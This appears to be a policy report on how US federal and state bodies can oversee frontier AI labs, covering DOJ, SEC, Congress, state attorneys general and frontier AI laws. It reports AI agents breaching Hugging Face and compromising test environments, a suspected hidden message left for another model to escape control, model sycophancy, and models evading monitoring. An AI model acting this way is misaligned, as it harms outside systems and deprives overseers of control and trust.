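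On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. Attorney General Todd Blanche had created it in a memorandum of 13 October. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* lists the FBI and the department's antitrust, fraud and national security divisions among its members. The task force is also the department's main contact with the White House Force.

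The memorandum asks prosecutors to notify the task force, if it requests notice, before they open an AI investigation and again before they file charges or settle. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that the memorandum does not expressly require the task force's approval, but the law firm expects the process to slow cases and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their side. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, the memorandum says the process should not delay cases and lets prosecutors skip notification if lives or evidence are at risk.

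The task force has no new power to inspect labs, and its purpose is partly to protect them. In his memorandum, Blanche emphasises safeguarding American leadership in AI from foreign governments and criminals. The task force has also absorbed the department's earlier AI task force, which Trump's officials set up to challenge state AI laws. The same group may therefore coordinate both an investigation of a developer and a lawsuit against a state trying to regulate that developer.

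The guidance it will write on how prosecutors should evaluate companies' compliance measures could still affect how labs keep records, because a lab that hopes for lenient treatment after an accident would have a reason to keep good logs beforehand. Stephen Weiss, a co-chair, said the department would press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave.

### What Anthropic's share sale changes

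The SEC polices what companies tell investors. Its anti-fraud rules apply to private share sales, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic have raised money. Anthropic took on further duties when it applied to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic published its registration statement, called an S-1, on 26 October. The document lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass government surveillance among the technology's risks, according to UA.News' *US FTC seeks testimony from Anthropic executives*. Anthropic also told investors that the FTC's inquiry could cost it a lot of money and force it to change the design of its models.

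An S-1 must not mislead investors about anything material, which roughly means anything a reasonable investor would consider important. If it does, buyers of the shares can sue, and the company has few defences. Its directors and the banks selling the shares can usually escape liability by showing they investigated with reasonable care. They therefore have good reason to ask Anthropic hard questions about its safety incidents before the sale, and Anthropic has good reason to answer.

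After the sale, a company has to file regular reports and disclose some events as they happen. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that gives listed companies four business days to report a cybersecurity incident once they judge it material. Materiality is a high threshold for a company as large as Anthropic. A false tip to the Philadelphia police reveals something worrying about a model, but it probably doesn't change the shares' value much. A near-miss could matter less to investors than the false tip even if it were more important for safety.

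The SEC can routinely examine the records of stockbrokers and investment advisers without suspecting them of wrongdoing, but it has no such power over AI labs. Stockbrokers and advisers handle or manage other people's money, and customers often can't see what happens to it. A company that issues its own shares owes investors accurate information, which its financial auditors help to check. SEC staff review a listed company's filings at least once every three years and can send it questions, but they don't visit the company to do this. To compel a lab to hand over internal records, the SEC would have to open an investigation into a possible breach of securities law and issue a subpoena.

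### Congress before and after January

Members of Congress started asking about the Hugging Face breach in August. One question from House Democrats was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). They also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but Republicans controlled the House, and only Speaker Mike Johnson could make that happen.

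House members had asked OpenAI for internal logs of the incident by the same date. The company provided some of them a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Representative Greg Casar was also dissatisfied with the outside investigation and wrote to Altman, "Providing hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release."

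Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, was in a stronger position because he chaired a subcommittee on disaster management. He opened an investigation on 9 September with a letter that gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He wanted the company to list every occasion since its founding when its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. Hawley called OpenAI's decision to continue testing "reckless" and objected that the outside investigators could not query the internal model, which was involved in 95% of the attack activity, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*.

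According to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson responded publicly that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Hawley had already complained in his letter that OpenAI redacted many important details about the internal model. In a separate letter, Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models. OpenAI was not required to answer either letter.

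This will change on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and gain the power to issue subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) puts their majorities at 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House. The incoming chairs have been explicit about their intentions. Robert Garcia, who expects to lead the House oversight committee, issued the two-word statement "Lawyer up" on election night.

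Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has the clearest plans on AI safety. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that one of her first hearings will cover it. At her request, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, tested whether public AI products could help terrorists. Its investigators got attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, each in under 12 hours. Much of the information was already online, but the office found that AI could do weeks or months of planning in hours. The investigators tested the products covertly, so the companies could not prepare. Investigators could not have tested an unreleased model this way.

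Hassan has advertised for investigators and an adviser on AI security and safety, according to National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027*. Such staff may prove as important as her new authority, because a committee needs people who can tell whether a lab's answer makes sense. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. A subpoena could get the leaders records of a past incident, but a lasting duty to report would require a statute.

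Hakeem Jeffries, the new majority's likely Speaker, has also promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department's handling of chip exports (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). Democrats haven't settled who will lead on AI, and some incoming chairs are lobbying against a special AI committee to protect their own jurisdictions.

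A company that ignores a congressional subpoena may not face quick consequences. Congress can refer a refusal for criminal prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and Trump will control the department until January 2029. Committees can also sue, but that takes time. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) predicts that subpoenas will be common and lawsuits selective, because both sides usually prefer to negotiate. Committees have an advantage over the FTC in that they can question executives in public and publish what they obtain. They will also set their agenda independently of the White House, which has resisted binding safety rules.

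### Is existing law enough?

Trump has argued that new regulation is unnecessary because the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies "will rein things in if we have to". He is partly right. The FTC did not need an AI statute to demand Anthropic's incident records or its executives' testimony, and section 5 applies even to risks that legislators have not thought of. The prospect of an investigation may also make a company more careful. Mogin Law says courts might one day hold developers liable for harm by autonomous agents even without proof of negligence, which would make the companies that control the safeguards pay for that harm. Courts would first have to decide whether an agent is a product or a service, and what counts as a defect in a system designed to act by itself.

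The main objection is that investigators tend to arrive after the harm. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, the breach followed in July, and the FTC sent its demand in October. If the early steps the New York Times reported did concern rogue agents, the FTC acted sooner than those dates suggest, but its inquiry did not stop the breach. A delay of several months is tolerable for a misleading advertisement or an expensive security failure, but it would be much less so if an agent caused mass casualties, which no later penalty could undo.

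Section 6(b) partly answers this objection, because the FTC could use it before anything went wrong. But officials would still see only what a lab chose to write, and they would have to ask good questions about systems they had never seen. In June, for example, nobody outside OpenAI knew that there was a message board, so officials would not have known to ask about it.

A settlement could give the FTC more lasting access. The FTC's data security settlements often run for 20 years, require regular outside assessments, and let the agency demand records without starting a new investigation. Similar terms for OpenAI or Anthropic would come much closer to a standing power to inspect than a single demand does. The FTC would first need a plausible claim that the company had broken consumer protection law, and the terms would bind only the company that settled.

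## State attorneys general and OpenAI

Two state attorneys general already have lasting terms with OpenAI like those an FTC settlement might produce. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, elected in most states. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to restructure in return for promises about safety decisions, advance notice and regular meetings. They had this power because a charity controls OpenAI. In 2026, nine states sued the company, mainly under consumer protection law, and a coalition led by New York subpoenaed it. Consumer protection law applies to every lab, but it doesn't give officials regular contact with companies they aren't investigating.

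### How a charity gave two states a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. It added a commercial arm under the nonprofit's control in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed to turn that arm into an independent public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. The nonprofit would have lost control of the business and turned to philanthropy in fields such as health and education.

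A charity's directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. A charity has no shareholders to sue if the directors transfer those assets for less than they are worth, so the law gives that job to the attorney general. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's charity statute also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. The signed agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025) cites this statute as the basis for his review.

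The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could each have sued over OpenAI's restructuring, and a lawsuit might have delayed it for years. Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank. Under pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring.

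### What OpenAI agreed to

These are the main terms of the California agreement. "The company" here means the new public benefit corporation.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits |
| Safety and Security Committee | Stays with the nonprofit, reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and has an approval right over the company's safety decisions |
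| Power to stop a model | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it |
| Committee chair | Sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's; may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors receive |
| Control | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them, as long as it holds a special class of shares |
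| Notice | 21 days before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material cut in its own rights or a headquarters outside California; advance notice, with no fixed period, of material changes to the committee's authority |
| Meetings | Senior company staff are available every quarter, or more often if needed, and nonprofit directors every six months |
| Information | "Timely information" about operations and progress for those meetings; all material facts about any change that requires 21 days' notice; a public report at least once a year |
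| Experts | The attorney general can hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to review those changes |

Delaware's published list contains many of the same terms as California's, including the committee's power to halt a release. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners who had opposed the original plan, compares the two sets of terms paragraph by paragraph and finds equivalent provisions on meetings, notice and experts. The campaigners also note that some of the committee's powers appear to be set out in a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published.

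The California agreement has no end date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. The nonprofit's control could still end, because its board may choose to give up the special shares. The nonprofit would probably have to tell Bonta first, since this would look like a change of control. The notice would not let him veto the decision, but he would have three weeks to decide whether to go to court.

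Disputes under the agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, so Bonta would not have to argue about jurisdiction. In its May 2025 letter to him, OpenAI (2025) listed the scope of his authority and the choice between California and Delaware law among the points its opponents were raising. The agreement includes no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to choose the remedy.

Both attorneys general can also sue the nonprofit's directors for failing in their duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain observes that the attorneys general could, in principle, intervene if the committee let a dangerous model go ahead for commercial reasons.

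### Is this continuing supervision?

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's quarterly meetings with OpenAI come closer to inspection at will than anything the federal government has. They take place whether or not anyone suspects a violation, and OpenAI cannot end them on its own. After the Hugging Face breach, Bonta's office could have used one to ask why no one heeded the warnings in May.

But OpenAI prepares the information for these meetings, and nobody there testifies under oath. The agreement doesn't let officials test a model, enter a data centre or choose which logs to read, and it doesn't require OpenAI to report incidents. The breach would not have triggered the 21-day notice, because it didn't change OpenAI's mission or who controls it.

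California law gives Bonta a stronger power than the agreement does. Section 12588 of the state's Government Code lets him investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes, and order people to testify and produce papers. It does not explicitly require him to suspect wrongdoing first. He could argue that records of the July test bear on whether the nonprofit's directors were doing their job. OpenAI might answer that the section covers a charity's affairs and accounts, not the technical logs of OpenAI's commercial arm. Even if Bonta won that argument, he could demand papers and question witnesses but would have no right to enter a lab or run its models.

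Much therefore depends on the Safety and Security Committee, which has far better access than either attorney general. OpenAI assigned it to oversee the review of the Hugging Face breach. Not For Private Gain doubts that part-time directors can oversee a company with thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts. At the time of the restructuring, every nonprofit director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The agreement required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board.

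Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. OpenAI did not answer a request for details of what would keep the nonprofit independent, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The nonprofit also has a financial reason to favour speed, because it received about 26% of the company and will get more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

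The campaigners want the attorneys general to insist that the committee write down its reasons for each important decision, such as one about a release. This would require little of OpenAI and would give officials a record made at the time to check after an accident. Now, they may have to rely on directors' memories.

### Why the other labs are beyond the reach of charity law

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. Not For Private Gain explains that under Delaware law, only shareholders have recourse if a public benefit corporation disregards its public purpose. Google belongs to Alphabet and xAI to SpaceX, both ordinary companies in this respect. None of the three labs has a charitable mission for an attorney general to enforce. OpenAI would have been in the same position if its original plan had gone through.

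Bonta said in September 2026 that his office was looking closely at both OpenAI and Anthropic over safety, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. With Anthropic, he would have to rely on other laws, such as consumer protection law or the state's AI statute, which his office enforces.

### Florida's criminal inquiry and lawsuit

Every state bans unfair or deceptive business practices in some form. Attorneys general have applied these laws mainly to what chatbots tell people, and Florida has gone furthest. CBS News' *Florida launches investigation into ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, over alleged risks to minors* reports that Attorney General James Uthmeier cited suicides among minors and a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people when he opened the investigation. His office also opened a criminal inquiry in April 2026, after prosecutors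 read the shooting suspect's conversations with ChatGPT. State officials allege that he asked it about weapons, ammunition and where crowds would be. OpenAI denies that its products were responsible.

So by the spring, prosecutors had read a suspect's chat logs. These are ordinary criminal evidence, and prosecutors can learn little from them about how OpenAI tests its models or decides to release them.

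Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, in the first such case by a state. The complaint's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). Florida alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT despite warnings from inside and outside the company, told parents it was safe, and collected children's data without proper oversight. It wants damages, the company's gains from the conduct, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state also wants an order against collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

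On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the judge for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI developing new models until it has more safeguards (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). No ruling had become public by early December. The request looks hard to win because judges usually want to see that the plaintiff will probably succeed and that waiting would cause lasting harm, and most of Florida's evidence concerns a product already on sale. Uthmeier would have to show why harm from today's ChatGPT justifies stopping work on models that nobody in Florida has used.

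### The subpoenas

New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June on behalf of a group of states. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) puts the group at 42, but that figure may have been confused with the number of attorneys general who wrote to the main AI companies in December 2025, which was also 42. The Wall Street Journal passage quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) gives no figure.

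The subpoena covers advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, health and consumer data, minors and older people, company policies, "deep learning models" and "model sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Most of these are standard consumer protection topics. The last two could also reach OpenAI's training and testing records, because the company can hardly explain why a model flatters people without them. OpenAI said it would engage constructively. Like an FTC demand, a subpoena leaves the company to search its own files.

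Alabama has asked about the Hugging Face breach directly. On 24 August, Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena over what he called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Alabama had already joined several other states in a letter demanding transparency. Marshall acted seven weeks before the FTC served its own demand.

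### Eight more lawsuits

On 14 October, the day of that FTC demand, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Including Florida, nine states have now sued the company. Of the eight, all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023 (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

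The states claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win people's trust and misled them about its safety, while the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. They argue that this breaks consumer protection law and is a public nuisance, an old legal term for conduct that endangers a community's health or safety. Nebraska also relies on its law on the design of online services for children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

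The states want penalties, damages, the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm, and changes to how ChatGPT works. Some also want OpenAI to delete minors' data. The most ambitious demand is a ban on developing models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Reuters, as carried by Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), attributes this demand to the states in general, while TheWrap attributes it, along with limits on advanced testing, to Arkansas. There is no accepted test for whether a model is aligned with human values, so a judge who granted the ban would struggle to tell when OpenAI had met the condition.

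OpenAI answered that it has built strong protections for teenagers and would rather work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The cases are at an early stage, and no court has found the allegations to be true.

### What discovery can reach

Once a lawsuit is under way, each side can demand evidence from the other through a process called discovery. The state can request documents, send written questions and make employees testify under oath. The evidence must be relevant to the claims, and the effort of producing it must be proportionate to the case. If OpenAI refused, the state could ask the judge to order it to comply. If OpenAI still held back, the judge could fine it or, in serious cases, let the jury assume that the missing evidence was damaging.

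A party to a lawsuit can obtain chat logs through discovery. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed. Florida's court rules, like the federal ones, also let a party ask to enter its opponent's property and inspect or test something there, which an FTC demand does not allow. A state would probably struggle to persuade a judge to send its experts into a data centre, but it would at least have a procedure for asking.

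The records a state can get depend on what it alleges. A claim that ChatGPT flatters distressed users would justify requests for sycophancy tests, complaints, launch approvals and messages from staff who wanted to delay a release. It would not obviously justify a request for transcripts of a hacking test. The October complaints, however, also cite cybersecurity incidents involving AI, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. The accusation also appears in the headline of an Associated Press story in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). If those allegations survive, the states will have a good argument for seeing the July logs.

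The attorneys general may have to wait for evidence, because OpenAI can first ask each court to dismiss the case, and some judges put discovery on hold while they decide. The company would also ask for a protective order, which restricts who may read confidential material and what they may do with it. An official who found evidence of a dangerous capability might then need the judge's permission to publish it or show it to CAISI's testers. Evidence used at a trial is more likely to become public, but most cases settle before trial.

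### From a settlement to a monitor

A settlement could give the states longer access than discovery does. Attorneys general often settle through a consent judgment, an agreement that a judge turns into a court order. OpenAI might agree to pay for an independent monitor who could read its logs and question its staff, and to report incidents to the states for several years. If it broke the terms, the states could ask the same judge to hold it in contempt, without having to prove the original case. A settlement can also go further than a verdict, because a company may agree to things the law does not require.

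States have obtained terms like these from other industries. Their settlement with three large drug distributors over opioids created an independent monitor to check how the companies handle suspicious orders. The 1998 settlement with the big cigarette makers required them to put documents from the litigation on public websites.

The October suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). In an overview of state enforcement on Mondaq, a law firm warns companies that such settlements may require nationwide changes even where state laws differ.

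But a monitor looks at whatever the lawsuit was about. In FOX Business' *Florida AG says OpenAI 'exposed' to billions in potential damages*, Uthmeier says his main aim is to keep children off ChatGPT unless parental controls are in place. A monitor appointed on those terms might spend years checking age limits and teenagers' conversations without seeing any tests of a hacking agent. To learn about frontier risks, the states would have to include internal models and security incidents in the settlement, which OpenAI would resist more than parental controls.

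### Broad laws and small offices

The states' great advantage is that they can act now, because they, like the FTC, can apply broad consumer laws to AI. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said the states would not "hold our breath" for Congress. Their number is also an advantage. If the FTC drops the issue, by its own choice or on White House orders, states such as New York and Alabama can continue. Attorneys general can share what they learn and divide the work, and a lab that satisfies one still has to deal with the others.

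The same laws are poorly suited to the most important risks at a frontier lab. An attorney general acts for a state's residents and normally has to connect the company's conduct to them, through something it told them or harm it caused or threatened. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had no customers. Marshall could argue that OpenAI misled Alabamians about how carefully it controls its systems, but he would need to point to a public claim that turned out to be false.

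Expertise is another problem. At least six states had previously used outside law firms to sue technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*. Outside lawyers can run a large case, but someone has to know which logs to ask for and notice when some are missing. METR's investigators, who do this work professionally, needed three visits to get a reasonably complete set. Delaware's account of its year-long review mentions lawyers and bankers but no AI specialists, and California's right to hire experts at OpenAI's expense covers only corporate transactions.

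Elections encourage attorneys general to take on AI companies. They probably also help explain why the cases concentrate on children, since voters care more about children than about test environments. They also change who is in charge. Alabama's term limits prevent Marshall from staying on past January 2027, and his successor can pursue the subpoena, narrow it or drop it. Bonta's agreement with OpenAI will remain in force whoever holds his office, unless a future attorney general and the company agree to end it.

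## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

The states suing OpenAI mostly rely on laws that cover every business. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws specifically for frontier developers. These laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but none of them lets officials examine a developer's records or enter its premises at will. Illinois's law comes closest, because from 2028 it will require large developers to open their records to an outside auditor every year. However, the developers will choose and pay the auditor, and the state will be entitled only to a redacted copy of the report.

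### What SB 53 makes developers promise

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers a company once the company begins a training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations, even if it never releases the model. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenues above $500 million.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets the law's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage and arises in one of three ways. A model could give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Without meaningful human oversight, it could carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. It could also escape the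 control of its developer or user.

The framework has to cover ten subjects. Those that matter most for oversight are how the developer:

- decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous
- judges whether its safeguards are good enough before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- uses outside evaluators
- protects unreleased model weights from theft
- manages the risk that a model used internally will get around the systems meant to watch it

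The law sets no standards on these subjects, so a developer could comply by honestly describing a weak approach. But a developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't, which gives companies some reason to promise less. They can also weaken a framework later if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

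Developers must send incident reports within 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. Urgent warnings, due within 24 hours, go to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident. A report only has to include the date, a short summary, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Developers that learn more later may amend their reports but don't have to. The office can forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public cannot obtain them through a records request, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary every year.

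The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. One million dollars is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to them.

### Who may speak to the state

An employee who knows what happened may be more useful to officials than a short report. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the information they disclose shows either a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

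If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

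These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found the same evidence while building a product would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not necessarily reports of dangers that break no law. SB 53 also protects covered employees only when they report to certain recipients, including the attorney general, federal authorities and colleagues with the power to act, but not outside evaluators. It therefore does not appear to protect the kind of conversation that two of the researchers OpenAI fired believe led to their dismissal.

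### Verifiers, auditors and the November recommendations

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess AI systems and models for safety. The framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to a press release from the office of the bill's author, California State Senator Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

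As their supporters describe them, neither law requires a frontier lab to admit anyone. Officials will decide who is qualified to verify models, but labs can choose whether to hire those verifiers. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that a state agency must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027.

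Newsom set those deadlines in an executive order on 18 September, after the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. He also asked for advice on putting verifiers inside labs and requiring a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down in an emergency. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have required outside audits and a kill switch. The bill would also have given officials more to read than any law now in force. Developers would have had to show the attorney general the auditor's unredacted report on request, according to LegiPlex.

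The governor's office published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. Four experts advised on them, including Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies AI alignment. The main proposals, as Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describe them, are these:

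| Subject | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Standards | The state, not the companies, sets baseline safety standards |
| Testing | Independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment |
| Auditors | The state licenses them and can revoke a licence for lack of independence or expertise |
| Choice of auditor | Consider having officials assign auditors to companies |
| Incidents | More kinds of event to report, within 48 hours instead of 15 days |
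| Shutdown | Developers show that they can shut a model down, and the state can order it in an emergency |
| AI that designs AI | The state can cap it, and developers disclose how much computing power they spend on it |
| Whistleblowers | Protection extends to contractors and former employees |

The proposal to have the state assign auditors could matter most for access. METR employee Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, because they want more work. An auditor chosen by the state would risk less by writing a critical report. But auditors would still be the ones inspecting the labs, and officials deciding whether to order a shutdown would depend on what auditors and companies told them.

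As of early December these are only recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom will soon hand over to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. CalMatters reports that in the same week as the recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, joining the nine states that had already taken the company to court. If his case survives, he can investigate the breach by using discovery to demand logs that SB 53 gives him no right to see.

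### New York creates an office and a register

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that brought the act closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The December version required developers to let the state's homeland security division and attorney general see unredacted copies of their safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also required them to hire an independent auditor every year. The amendment that replaced it kept neither requirement. The right of access was the strongest that any of the three states had granted its own officials, and New York gave it up before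 anyone could use it.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's thresholds, its definition of a critical safety incident and nearly all of its requirements for what developers' published frameworks must cover. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which California does not. It has no whistleblower section.

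The act's main addition is an office for frontier AI within the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that regulates banks and insurers. Large developers pay for the office in proportion to their size or in other shares set by the department, so it doesn't depend entirely on the state budget. The office receives incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use. Developers can choose a different schedule for those summaries in California, but need the office's agreement to do so in New York. The office can also make rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

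Large developers also have to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement names the company, its offices in the state, its main owners and three people officials can contact. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if something important changes. SB 53 has no such register. A developer could still keep quiet about a large model and not register, but it would then be breaking a specific rule.

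The requirement resembles a licence, but the act doesn't require a company to pass a safety test before filing. The fine for not registering is also small. PolicyRisk puts it at $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, or $365,000 for a full year.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. A company can't gain time by putting off its conclusion. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, a developer's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation.

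### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois' SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026. The state House had passed it by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't need a published framework or an audit until 1 January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit requirement a significant step beyond California's and New York's laws.

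The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to be a third party with demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result. It doesn't need the state's approval for its choice of auditor.

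The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its own premises and may forbid copying, taking notes or removing anything.

The word "materials" could plausibly include logs. If a developer's framework promises that staff will review every alert about an agent trying to reach the internet, an auditor can hardly tell whether they do so without reading the alerts and the records of what staff did next. Access to model weights is harder to justify because the act doesn't mention them or give the auditor a right to run tests. An auditor would have to argue that it could not check a particular promise without the weights. The act also doesn't say who settles a dispute over what is reasonably necessary. A developer that never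 hires an auditor faces a penalty, but one that hires an auditor and withholds some files could more easily argue that it complied.

The audit checks compliance with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so the auditor doesn't directly check whether the developer reported every incident. The auditor might still find an unreported one, because the framework has to explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed it.

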